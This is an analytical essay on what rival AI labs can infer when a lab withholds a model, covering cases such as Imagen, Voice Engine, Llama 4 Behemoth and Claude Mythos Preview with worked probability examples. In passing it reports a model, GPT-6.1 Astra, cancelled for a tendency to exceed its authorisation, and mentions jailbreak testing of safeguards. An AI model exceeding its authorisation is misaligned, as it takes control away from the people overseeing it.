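A competitor undermined Google's decision to withhold a model sooner than one undermined OpenAI's. Google Research's *Imagen* gave possible misuse and biased training data as reasons for withholding the image generator. The data included a web-scraped collection known to contain pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In early tests, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Meanwhile, OpenAI was letting 1,000 new users a week try its rival system, DALL-E 2, according to Information Age. Three months after Google's announcement, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. Willison (2022) explained in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could download the model and run it at home.

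Someone who wanted to harass a neighbour with fake pictures no longer needed Imagen, so withholding it now did little to prevent misuse. The argument about stereotypes still applied, because other companies' biased pictures didn't make Imagen's any less biased. Google nevertheless began offering Imagen to selected business customers in May 2023. Yang (2023), in *Google Cloud advances generative AI at I/O*, mentions built-in content moderation, so Google could say that it had added the safeguards it lacked in 2022. But competition may also have hurried Imagen's release, as it had Bard's.

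Google has since moved on from Imagen. Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* told developers that every Imagen model would shut down as early as 17 August 2026. The replacements allow pictures of people by default and always add a watermark. The watermark helps to expose fakes but does nothing about stereotypes, which were also a concern in 2022. People have since used image generators for harassment and misinformation, the two abuses that Imagen's researchers had warned of. Google was right about the risk, but its restraint could not prevent the harm once other companies had released similar tools.

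Voice cloning was already causing harm when OpenAI announced Voice Engine. Fortune (2024) reported that startups were selling the technology and that authorities in New Hampshire were investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden. The most optimistic companies had made voice cloning available even though three large labs held back, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. OpenAI could still avoid adding to the supply, and it used the announcement to urge banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

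According to BGR, which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI had planned to offer Voice Engine to 100 developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, and had already set prices. It postponed the launch and, three weeks later, presented the system as a preview for a few partners. OpenAI said any broad release should include a check that the original speaker was knowingly taking part, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system would refuse to copy.

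A year later OpenAI still had not released it. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices, limited to eligible customers "to ensure safe use". In September 2026, OpenAI added custom voices to a newer speech model (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*). Customers who want to clone a voice must now upload a recording of the speaker reading a set sentence of consent, and OpenAI rejects the request if that voice doesn't match the sample. This check is the first of the two safeguards OpenAI called for in 2024. Any developer can create a voice from a written description, but may not ask for an imitation of a named person.

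Other labs have adopted similar rules. xAI offers voice cloning from about a minute of speech, but the speaker must first read a phrase aloud to prove that the voice is theirs. Meta has apparently not released Voicebox, but in August 2025 it launched a tool that dubs Facebook and Instagram videos in the creator's own voice. Viewers see a discreet label, according to 9to5Mac's *Facebook and Instagram now offer AI-powered dubbing for video creators* (2025). Microsoft said in 2024 that it would not release VASA-1, which makes a single photograph appear to speak, until it was certain that people would use it responsibly and legally.

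OpenAI had cited the election as a special concern, but it kept cloning restricted for two years after the vote, so the election can't have been the whole reason. It also didn't open the service to everyone when competitors did. This restraint makes its worry about impersonation more credible. The consent recording shows how specific that worry was, because it is a good safeguard against impersonation but useless against almost anything else.

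### More general models went ahead

None of these labs slowed its work on general models at the time. The year after releasing GPT-2, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large, and began selling access to it. Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing a month after describing VALL-E. Google introduced PaLM 2, its next general language model, when it announced that customers could try Imagen.

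The Stack pointed out that Meta withheld Voicebox only months after giving researchers its LLaMA language models, and despite Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. In August 2026, Meta said it would publish the weights (the trained parameters) of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). Anyone can download and modify a model whose weights are public, and the lab cannot take it back. So Meta was prepared to permanently give up control of a powerful general model while keeping a voice cloner from 2023 private.

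This is consistent if Meta considers fraud likely and loss of control remote. A phone scam needs only a convincing voice and a frightened relative. But Meta's decision about Voicebox would have looked the same whether Meta had studied loss of control carefully and dismissed it or had never studied it.

OpenAI withheld one feature of GPT-4o because of impersonation but went ahead with the general model. GPT-4o, which it announced in May 2024, could understand and produce speech directly and was a far more general system than Voice Engine. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) explained that, in keeping with its caution about Voice Engine, the company would limit GPT-4o to a few preset voices supplied by professional actors. A rival that saw only the restriction on voices and concluded that OpenAI was nervous about advanced AI would have been wrong about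 GPT-4o.

### What a refusal shows about the lab

A rival may still learn something about the lab from such restraint, if not about catastrophic risk. Someone at OpenAI was able to postpone a product that already had a name, a launch date and a price list. The company then applied the same rule to GPT-4o, a much more important product, and later built one of the safeguards it had said a wider release would need. Many companies have safety principles, but far fewer have shown that those principles can stop a launch. If a lab has a working process for stopping launches, its later decisions about more dangerous models deserve more attention.

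Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab has such a process. A lab with the process acts on its test of whether a new general model is dangerous, and the test is right 75 percent of the time. A lab without it ignores the test and withholds the model 25 percent of the time for unrelated reasons. If the lab withholds the model, the rival should double its odds that the model is dangerous. If the lab releases it, the rival should multiply those odds by 0.67. Now suppose the lab has previously withheld a voice cloner, and this raises the rival's estimate that the process exists to 80 percent. The multipliers become 2.6 for withholding the general model and 0.47 for releasing it. Starting from even odds, the rival should then put the chance of danger at 72 percent instead of 67 if the lab withholds the model, and at 32 percent instead of 40 if the lab releases it.

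The earlier refusal therefore makes a later release more reassuring and later restraint more worrying. This is a problem for anyone who cites withheld voice cloners as a sign that labs fear AI in general. If these labs are able to withhold a model, their decision to release their general models suggests that they thought those models acceptable.

All of this assumes the process includes a good test for the danger in question. Anyone can hear that a cloned voice would fool a bank, but it is much harder to demonstrate whether a model would escape control. For GPT-4o, OpenAI said it was examining risks in areas such as social psychology, bias and misinformation. A lab can be excellent at finding such problems and still approve a model that is dangerous in a way nobody tested for. In that case, neither releasing nor withholding a model reveals much about the untested danger.

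A process also depends on the people who run it. The GPT-2 decision dates from 2019, when OpenAI was a small research organisation with no chatbot product, and several of its senior safety staff have since left. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of how it would treat a dangerous general model than either GPT-2 or Voice Engine, because that model's tendency to exceed its authorisation bears much more directly on control than the ability to imitate voices does.

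## The view that the lab had nothing it could release

A lab can hold back only a model that it could otherwise release. Sometimes the model that outsiders credit to a lab doesn't exist, isn't good enough to be worth launching, or costs too much to run for large numbers of customers. In each case the lab releases nothing, which looks from outside like a decision to hold back.

A lab with no model clearly cannot release one, but it is much less clear that a lab is unable to release a model when the obstacle is cost, because it can nearly always serve a few customers at a high enough price.

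In the four-lab example, every rival certainly had a comparable model. Suppose instead that the fourth lab thinks each rival has only a 50 percent chance of having one. Like a rival that is waiting for others to go first, a rival without a model stays silent however safe release would be. The likelihood ratio of a rival's silence therefore falls from 3 to 1.4. The silence is also evidence about whether the rival has a model. If danger and safety are equally likely, a rival that has a model and follows its test releases it half the time, while a rival without one releases nothing. Seeing no release should therefore lower the estimated chance that the rival has a model from 50 to 33 percent.

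### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, asked what buyers should infer when a seller says nothing about its product. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and the seller knows the quality and can prove it for free. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 50, every seller above 50 would gain by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers' products would then average 25, so every seller above 25 would disclose too. This repeats until only a seller with the worst possible product has no reason to disclose, so buyers who understand the argument infer from silence that the product is the worst possible.

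Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that this fails if outsiders think the seller may have nothing to disclose. A seller with bad news can then hide among those with no news, because nobody can prove that they know nothing. Let u be the chance that a seller has no information. With the same range of qualities, an informed seller stays silent if its quality is below

t = 100 × √u / (1 + √u)

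If u is 25 percent, t is 33. Half of the silent sellers then have nothing to disclose, and the other half have products between 0 and 33. If u is 1 percent, t falls to 9, and silence is almost as strong a sign of a bad product as in the original argument.

A lab that tested a model for danger and got a reassuring result would normally launch the model or at least publish the result. If everyone knew that a rival had finished and tested a model, its silence would suggest a bad result. But if the rival may have had no model to test, its silence is much weaker evidence of one.

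Announcing that it is holding back an impressive model is good advertising for a lab, because investors would see having no model as bad news. A lab that says nothing is therefore more likely to have nothing impressive.

These results depend on the assumption that disclosure has no downside for the lab, though. In practice, it shows competitors what is possible and may attract the government's attention. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally since 24 February 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026), but the public heard of the model only a month later, through a leak.

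In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously. When he looked in Western journals for a response in 1942, he found nothing on fission, and the leading physicists in the field were no longer appearing in the journals either. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. He was right about the secrecy, and he had good grounds for ruling out inability, since these physicists had been publishing on fission until recently. His case is therefore a closer parallel to a lab that suddenly stops publishing on a subject than to one that never had anything to publish.

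### Three missing models

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was responding to an open letter that asked labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He criticised the letter and said OpenAI was doing other things with GPT-4 that raised safety issues, though his remark about GPT-5 could easily have passed for agreement.

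That November, Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5. In December 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the project had been under way for more than 18 months, so it began within about two months of his earlier remark. At least two large training runs had produced disappointing results. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. For most of the time between that earlier remark and the launch, a rival would have been wrong to think OpenAI was holding GPT-5 back out of fear, because at first there was no such model and later OpenAI's attempts were not good enough.

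In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models and previewed a larger one, Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed Behemoth to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it, and that some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to release. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model but was holding it back because it had done poorly in internal tests.

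Later that month, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Someone who knew only about the letter and the missing model might have thought Meta was withholding the model over those concerns. Meta appears never to have released Behemoth. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came a year later. In a passage quoted in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Meta said the release followed a "ground-up overhaul" of its AI work.

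In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed a promised open-weight model, which it had already delayed once, saying it needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, records Altman's explanation that OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were out. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's model would have looked weak next to Kimi K2, a strong open model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released on the day of the announcement.

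OpenAI released its models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, 25 days later. It also published a study in which its researchers had trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The model still did not reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had said it needed tests of this kind, and they addressed the particular danger of open weights, which is that anyone can retrain them. This makes safety the more likely reason for the delay, although OpenAI could also have used the time to improve the model. A rival that raised its estimate of the danger because of the delay should have reversed most of that increase in August, when OpenAI published a reassuring result.

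### Why Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos Preview

Behemoth was too weak to release, but hardly anyone thought that of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and offered it to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text in which labs measure use). Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free credits.

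In the system card, Anthropic said it decided against general release "largely" because of Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic added that its safety framework had not required the decision. It considered catastrophic risks low overall, and thought the risk from new chemical or biological weapons would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone.

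Anthropic said it was worried about hacking, and it had not committed in advance to withholding a model that posed that risk. When OpenAI delayed Astra that August, it could cite a threshold published years earlier. Anthropic had no such threshold to cite, so its motives were more open to suspicion.

There was good evidence that Mythos's skills were real. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that Mythos had found almost 300 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, compared with about 20 for an earlier model (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). In another test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios. Some people still thought Anthropic was exaggerating. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, compared the announcement to OpenAI's handling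 of GPT-2.

A model can be both dangerous and too expensive to offer widely, so proof that Mythos Preview could hack doesn't show why Anthropic withheld it.

### The explanation from computing cost

Some of the best evidence that cost mattered dates from before the announcement. In late March, a configuration error exposed thousands of unpublished Anthropic files, including draft blog posts about the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes a draft in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said it was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release". The same drafts also described the danger from hackers. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic planned to release the model first to organisations that would use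 it to strengthen their own software, giving them a head start against AI-driven attacks.

These were only drafts, but Anthropic wrote them before anyone outside knew there was anything to criticise, so it was not answering critics. They suggest that fear of hacking determined who would get the model first, and that cost was a reason to delay general release that would have applied even to a harmless model.

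Anthropic was also short of computing power for the models it already sold. Its annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of the year, and its services had become less reliable because it did not have enough server capacity, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. Ben Thompson of Stratechery argued a week after the announcement that the main cost of a wide release would be an opportunity cost, because Anthropic could not use the chips running Mythos for its other customers. Flat-fee subscribers would make this worse, since they pay nothing extra for heavy use.

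Thompson added a second commercial motive, protection against distillation, which would also help Anthropic keep its prices high. He still took the danger seriously and supported giving defenders early access, reasoning that if Mythos was not a major security threat, some later model would be.

OpenAI had already put the shortage explanation to investors. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic*, that OpenAI sent investors a note in the week of the announcement claiming a growing lead in computing power. The note cited an earlier piece in which Thompson suggested that limited capacity might have influenced Anthropic's decision. OpenAI put its own capacity in 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. Labs rarely put their interpretation of a rival's restraint in writing, but this note is poor evidence of what OpenAI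 believed. It was meant to impress investors, and suggesting that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve its best model suited that purpose better than suggesting that Anthropic had found a danger.

The US government also doubted Anthropic's capacity. In late April it opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, cite a Wall Street Journal report that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use.

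Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). But the question was about adding roughly 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had access. A lab could have enough capacity for 120 organisations but far too little for everyone with a Claude account. On the wider question, Anthropic said it had restricted the model purely for safety. Lee (2026) reported this in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, and added that sceptics were growing louder. Anthropic's explanation is hard to reconcile with the leaked drafts. Anthropic may have solved the cost problem between March and April, but the high price of Mythos Preview suggests that it hadn't.

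### What changed between April and June

On 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the partners who already had Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, attributed the timing to greater confidence in the safeguards.

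The safeguards had changed. Anthropic had built new classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect misuse. When they flag a request about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic also started keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks. It admitted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests.

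A lab waiting only for more chips would have had little reason to annoy paying customers in this way. But Anthropic had publicly called the model dangerous, so it could hardly have released it without safeguards, whatever it believed. One of the new classifiers also detects attempts at distillation, so the safeguards served Thompson's second commercial motive too.

Fable 5 also cost less, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was 60 percent below the price of Mythos Preview, which never went on general release. Anthropic said that users would generally find Mythos 5 at least as good as the Preview. The lower price fits the leaked plan to make the model more efficient before general release, though Anthropic could have cut its profit margin instead.

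New computing capacity is a weaker explanation for the timing. The largest addition that Ghaffary mentions, about 3.5 gigawatts through Google and Broadcom, doesn't start until 2027. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* noted that capacity from this deal and other new ones would take time to arrive. Anthropic was still rationing capacity in June. Quartz (2026) reported that it included Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge subscribers separately after that until supply caught up with demand.

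This rationing also weakens the claim that a shortage forced Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. In June, Anthropic handled a shortage by charging for use and limiting flat-fee plans. It could have done the same in April and sold the Preview, at its higher price, to any business willing to pay. Perhaps the Preview used too much computing power for even this to be practical. But a lab that badly needed to save capacity for its best-paying customers probably wouldn't have offered $100 million in free credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the Preview's price.

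Other events may have influenced the launch date. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share listing just over a week earlier, and investors would presumably have welcomed a new product. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, so withholding a model with similar hacking skills protected the public less than it had in April. Amodei had guessed in May that other labs were one to three months behind, so if Anthropic had wanted only to give defenders a head start, that head start was running out by June. He had also said that companies had fixed only a small fraction of the flaws Mythos had found. Unless they fixed most of the rest within five weeks, Anthropic was relying on its classifiers rather than on completed fixes.

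### One model, two sets of customers

The prices and the safeguards changed together, so the release of Fable 5 alone can't show which had been holding Anthropic back. Comparing it with Mythos 5 is more informative. Mythos 5 runs on the same model and launched at the same price, but Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners. Any difference in running costs must be small, since Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions never used the older model. Computing cost therefore can't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 but not Fable 5.

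The pattern continued as prices fell:

| Model | Launched in 2026 | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 / $125 | Selected partners |
| Fable 5 | June | $10 / $50 | Anyone |
| Mythos 5 | June | $10 / $50 | Vetted partners |
| Fable 5.1 | September | $10 / $50 | Anyone |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | $8 / $40 | Vetted users |

In September, Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that model at about two-thirds less than the Preview, but Anthropic still limits access to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. If cost had been the only obstacle, Anthropic would not have needed to keep vetting customers after prices fell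 this far.

Thompson became less sceptical after trying Fable 5. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he wrote that he could believe the model was better at exploiting security flaws and that the cautious roll-out had been justified. He also thought that Anthropic's sincere beliefs about safety tended to coincide with its commercial interests. *Behold Mythos!*, also from The Batch, mentions observers who thought Anthropic emphasised safety to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. But the article says it was reasonable to split the model into two versions while security teams were still preparing.

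Reasons other than safety could also explain the restriction on Mythos 5. Anthropic was expanding access in consultation with the US government, which had opposed the expansion in April, so officials may have been responsible for part of the restriction. Anthropic also had to consider its reputation and possible liability if criminals used a model it had publicly called dangerous.

The evidence suggests that Anthropic had two sufficient reasons not to release Mythos Preview generally in April. Concern about hacking would probably have kept it off the general market even if it had been cheap, since the same concern best explains the limits on Mythos 5. Cost would probably have delayed the general release of even a harmless model.

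That makes the April decision weak evidence of danger, even if Anthropic was sincere. Suppose a rival thinks there was an 80 percent chance that cost alone would have prevented general release in April, and that otherwise Anthropic followed a test that was right 75 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.1, so a rival that started at even odds should put the probability that an unguarded release is dangerous at 53 percent.

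The June decision to restrict Mythos 5 deserves more weight. Cost no longer explains it, but government pressure or Anthropic's concern for its reputation might. If there was a 40 percent chance that these would have led Anthropic to restrict the model whatever its test showed, the ratio is 1.5, and a rival relying on that decision alone should raise its estimate from 50 percent to 61. The rival should not simply add the April evidence, because Anthropic may have based both decisions on the same tests.

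Neither figure applies to a model with strong safeguards, which Anthropic was willing to sell to anyone. A rival therefore has to decide whether its product is more like Fable 5 or Mythos 5. AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, so for a determined hacker, the version they tested was closer to Mythos 5.

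## Can behaviour alone separate the motives?

OpenAI had two reasons to hold back in September 2026, as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary safety pause that rival labs might join. The company was also short of computing capacity. Either fear or a lack of computing capacity could lead a lab to pause training, so a pause alone would not show the motive.

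### Why one choice cannot reveal a belief

Even a lab that thinks only about possible harm doesn't reveal its risk judgment by holding back. Suppose it compares its gain from a step, G, with the loss it would itself suffer if the step went wrong, L. If it puts the probability of harm at p, it holds back when

p × L > G

Lab A sees a 1 percent risk of losing 1,000, against a gain of 5, while Lab B sees a 20 percent risk of losing 10, against a gain of 1. Their expected losses are 10 and 2, each twice the gain, so both labs hold back. Even someone who could measure their reluctance might see no difference between them, although Lab B thinks harm is 20 times as likely.

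An observer can infer only that p is above G/L, which is 0.5 percent for Lab A and 10 percent for Lab B. Outsiders seldom know G or L. L is also the lab's own loss, so it may be high for a company with a large business to protect even when the public would suffer little.

Economists face the same problem when they infer people's beliefs from their behaviour. Manski (2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game in *Measuring Expectations*. One player offers another a share of some money, and if the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters took as a sign that people value fairness. Manski considered six types of proposer, combining selfish or fair-minded preferences with three different beliefs about which offers would be accepted. Four of the six offer half. With $10 to divide, a selfish proposer who thinks even an offer of nothing has a 50 percent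 chance of being accepted will offer $2.50. A selfish proposer who expects very low offers to be refused will offer $5, and so will two of the three fair-minded types.

Assuming that one knows the other side's beliefs can make the inference worse. Manski had earlier studied how young people decide whether to stay in education. If they ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, if a rival releases a model that would have failed a lab's own test, the lab may think the rival is reckless when the rival never ran that test. Manski concluded that research on such decisions "cannot prosper on choice data alone" and recommended asking people what they expect.

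### Adding other motives to the four-lab example

When safety was the only motive, the fourth lab put the probability of danger at 90 percent after its own "safe" test and three rivals' restraint. Now suppose that each rival has a 60 percent chance of holding back anyway, for a reason that has nothing to do with danger or with the other rivals. Otherwise it follows its test, which is right 75 percent of the time. The probability that it holds back is

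0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 if release is dangerous

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 if release is safe

The likelihood ratio of its restraint is 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, instead of 3. Three such rivals multiply the odds of danger by 1.29 cubed, or 2.13, and the lab's own test multiplies them by 1/3. Starting from even odds,

odds of danger = 2.13 × 1/3 = 0.71 to 1

which is a probability of 41 percent. The fourth lab should now think release more likely safe than dangerous.

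The result changes again if one shared cause, such as a law or a chip shortage, stops all three rivals together 60 percent of the time, and otherwise all three follow their tests. The probability that all three hold back is then

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75³ = 0.769 if release is dangerous

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25³ = 0.606 if release is safe

The lab's own test alone gives odds of danger of 1 to 3, a probability of 25 percent. Together, the three acts of restraint have a likelihood ratio of only 1.27, which raises the odds to 0.42 to 1, or about 30 percent.

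Restraint is so uninformative here because unanimity is itself a sign of a shared cause. Three separate tests seldom all come out "dangerous", so when all three rivals hold back, the fourth lab should raise its estimate that something is stopping them all from 60 percent to 93. Additional rivals can therefore make the evidence weaker. The fourth lab's estimate of danger depends on their number as follows:

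| Why rivals hold back | One rival | Three rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only because of their tests | 50% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| Tests, or a separate reason for each rival | 30% | 41% | 80% |
| Tests, or one reason shared by all | 30% | 30% | 26% |

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from one another's choices, describes people's tendency to treat information from several others as independent even when it has a common source. Economists call this correlation neglect. A lab that made this mistake with ten rivals would estimate the probability of danger at 80 percent when it should be 26 percent.

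Suppose one of the three rivals releases its model while the other two still hold back. If each rival had its own reasons for holding back, the probability of danger falls from 41 percent to 16 percent. But if the fourth lab had suspected a shared cause, the probability rises from 30 percent to 50 percent, because the release shows that nothing was stopping all three. The other two must therefore have had "dangerous" results, which balance the "safe" results of the releasing rival and the fourth lab.

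The 60 percent figure is only an assumption, and AI labs have produced too few cases to estimate it well, whereas drug companies have produced thousands. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to classify the reasons given for stopping 28,561 clinical trials early. About 3 percent stopped because of safety or side effects, and 37 percent because too few patients enrolled. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* covers 312 trials in China. The most common reason for stopping was a commercial or strategic decision, at 27 percent.

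If the motives are separate and a lab has a 60 percent chance of holding back anyway, a bad test result is the only reason in a quarter of all cases of restraint. If that share were 3 percent, as in the larger set of drug trials, the fourth lab should put the probability of danger at only 27 percent.

But companies' stated reasons may understate their doubts. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues compared the reasons given for stopping trials with the genetic evidence for the idea behind each drug. This evidence was unusually weak for trials officially stopped for lack of patients, but not for those stopped because of COVID-19. The researchers suspect that some sponsors had lost confidence in the drug. Those doubts were probably about the drug's effectiveness rather than its safety, so these trials are more like Meta's Behemoth than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra.

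### When a long record stops being informative

A rival may be able to learn from years of observation what it cannot learn from one decision, because weak evidence can add up. If each act of restraint has an independent likelihood ratio of 1.29, five of them outweigh one "safe" test. But this learning can fail when the people being watched want different things, as Smith and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*. They called the result confounded learning, in which "history offers no decisive lessons for anyone".

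*Information Cascades and Social Learning* gives a simple example in which two equally common types of people have opposite aims. Suppose half of all labs hold back when their tests look bad and release when they look good. The other half are racers, who do the opposite, as in the pre-emption race described earlier. If tests are right 75 percent of the time, a lab chosen at random holds back half the time whether release is dangerous or safe, so even a hundred such decisions give no evidence about which is true.

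An uneven mix doesn't always help. Smith and Sørensen imagine a highway on which 70 percent of drivers are going to Houston and 30 percent to Dallas, but nobody is sure which of two roads leads where. Drivers can see which road earlier drivers took, but not where those drivers were going. The busier road should be the one to Houston, but the more drivers rely on earlier traffic, the less they use their own information, and their beliefs can settle at a point where the traffic would look the same whichever road led to Houston.

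The same could happen with labs. Suppose 70 percent are cautious and 30 percent are racers. Past restraint has convinced most cautious labs that release is dangerous, so their own tests hardly matter to them. They hold back 90 percent of the time if it really is dangerous and 75 percent if it is safe. Racers still respond strongly to their tests, and hold back 30 percent of the time if release is dangerous and 65 percent if it is safe. Overall, the share of labs that hold back is

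0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72 if release is dangerous

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.72 if release is safe

Every lab's decision still depends partly on its test, but an observer who doesn't know which labs are racers learns nothing from the decisions. Since new decisions no longer change anyone's beliefs, this situation can last indefinitely.

Smith and Sørensen also proved that confounding requires at least two types with opposed preferences. Labs that differ only in how much they care about money or safety don't meet this condition. None of them becomes more eager to release when the danger is greater, so their restraint is never evidence of safety, and it remains evidence of danger as long as some of them respond to their tests. Confounding is a serious worry only if some labs are more eager to go ahead when they are more afraid. A lab that merely thinks "someone else will do it anyway"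 may ignore its test, which makes its own restraint uninformative but doesn't cancel out the evidence from other labs' restraint.

Confounding is also unlikely to last when actors have more than two options and sometimes get very strong evidence. Labs have at least four options, since they can train a model, use it internally, offer it to partners or sell it to everyone. An outsider who records only whether a model is on sale misses some of the information in these choices.

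Differences in preferences can even make learning easier. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* describes a finding by Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers (2006) that observers can eventually learn the truth if preferences vary widely enough, because private evidence then always affects somebody's choice. But observers have to know how common each preference is. In a model where a large population watches one another over many rounds, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020) found that even a tiny error about this can eventually make people almost certain of something false. A lab watching four rivals over a few years is more likely to have too little evidence than to be misled by a slow build-up of errors.

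The outcomes of a release are also hard to interpret. In *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026), people see the results of others' choices but not the choices themselves. A parent who sees few sick children can't tell whether a disease is mild or most families have vaccinated. A lab that sees few incidents after its rivals' releases can't tell whether such models are harmless or the rivals have good safeguards it doesn't know about. Danenberg and Wolitzky show that in such cases more accurate private information can prevent people from learning from one another, because it makes their hidden choices harder to predict. Better secret tests would help each lab make its own decisions, but each might then find its rivals' safety records harder to interpret.

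### What each motive predicts

A lab's decisions become more informative when its circumstances change. Wang (2021), in *Fragility of Confounded Learning*, extended Smith and Sørensen's model by adding occasional shocks, visible to everyone, that make one option more or less attractive. For learning to stay confounded, choices would have to be uninformative both with and without the shock, and Wang proved that this almost never happens.

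Suppose demand for the new models jumps, making every lab keener to release. Cautious labs now hold back 80 percent of the time if release is dangerous and 50 percent if it is safe, while racers hold back 20 percent of the time if it is dangerous and 50 percent if it is safe. Overall, 62 percent of labs hold back if release is dangerous and 50 percent if it is safe, so restraint has a likelihood ratio of 1.24 instead of 1. Wang's shocks recur and come from outside the group. The end of a chip shortage fits this description better than a rival's launch, which may depend on the rival's own view of the danger.

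Outsiders can therefore compare how labs behave in different places and as conditions change. The motives found in earlier cases lead to these rough predictions:

| Motive | Where the lab holds back | For how long | Internal use | When a rival goes first | Once the stated obstacle is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe | Everywhere | Until evidence or safeguards improve | Restricted too | Usually keeps holding back | Proceeds with new safeguards |
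| Fear of narrow misuse | Everywhere | Until it can prevent that misuse | Continues | May follow, since withholding now prevents less | Proceeds with specific safeguards |
| Waiting for others | Everywhere | Until a rival has tested the market | Continues, if it has a model | Follows within months | Still waits if no rival has moved |
| Protecting a business | Everywhere | Until waiting costs more than launching | Continues | Follows quickly | Still waits if competition is weak |
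| Publicity | Everywhere | Briefly | Continues | Follows quickly | Proceeds soon |
| Law | Where the law applies | Until the rules are clear | Continues | Keeps holding back | Proceeds soon |
| Government request | Usually everywhere | Until officials agree | Sometimes restricted | Keeps holding back | Proceeds soon |
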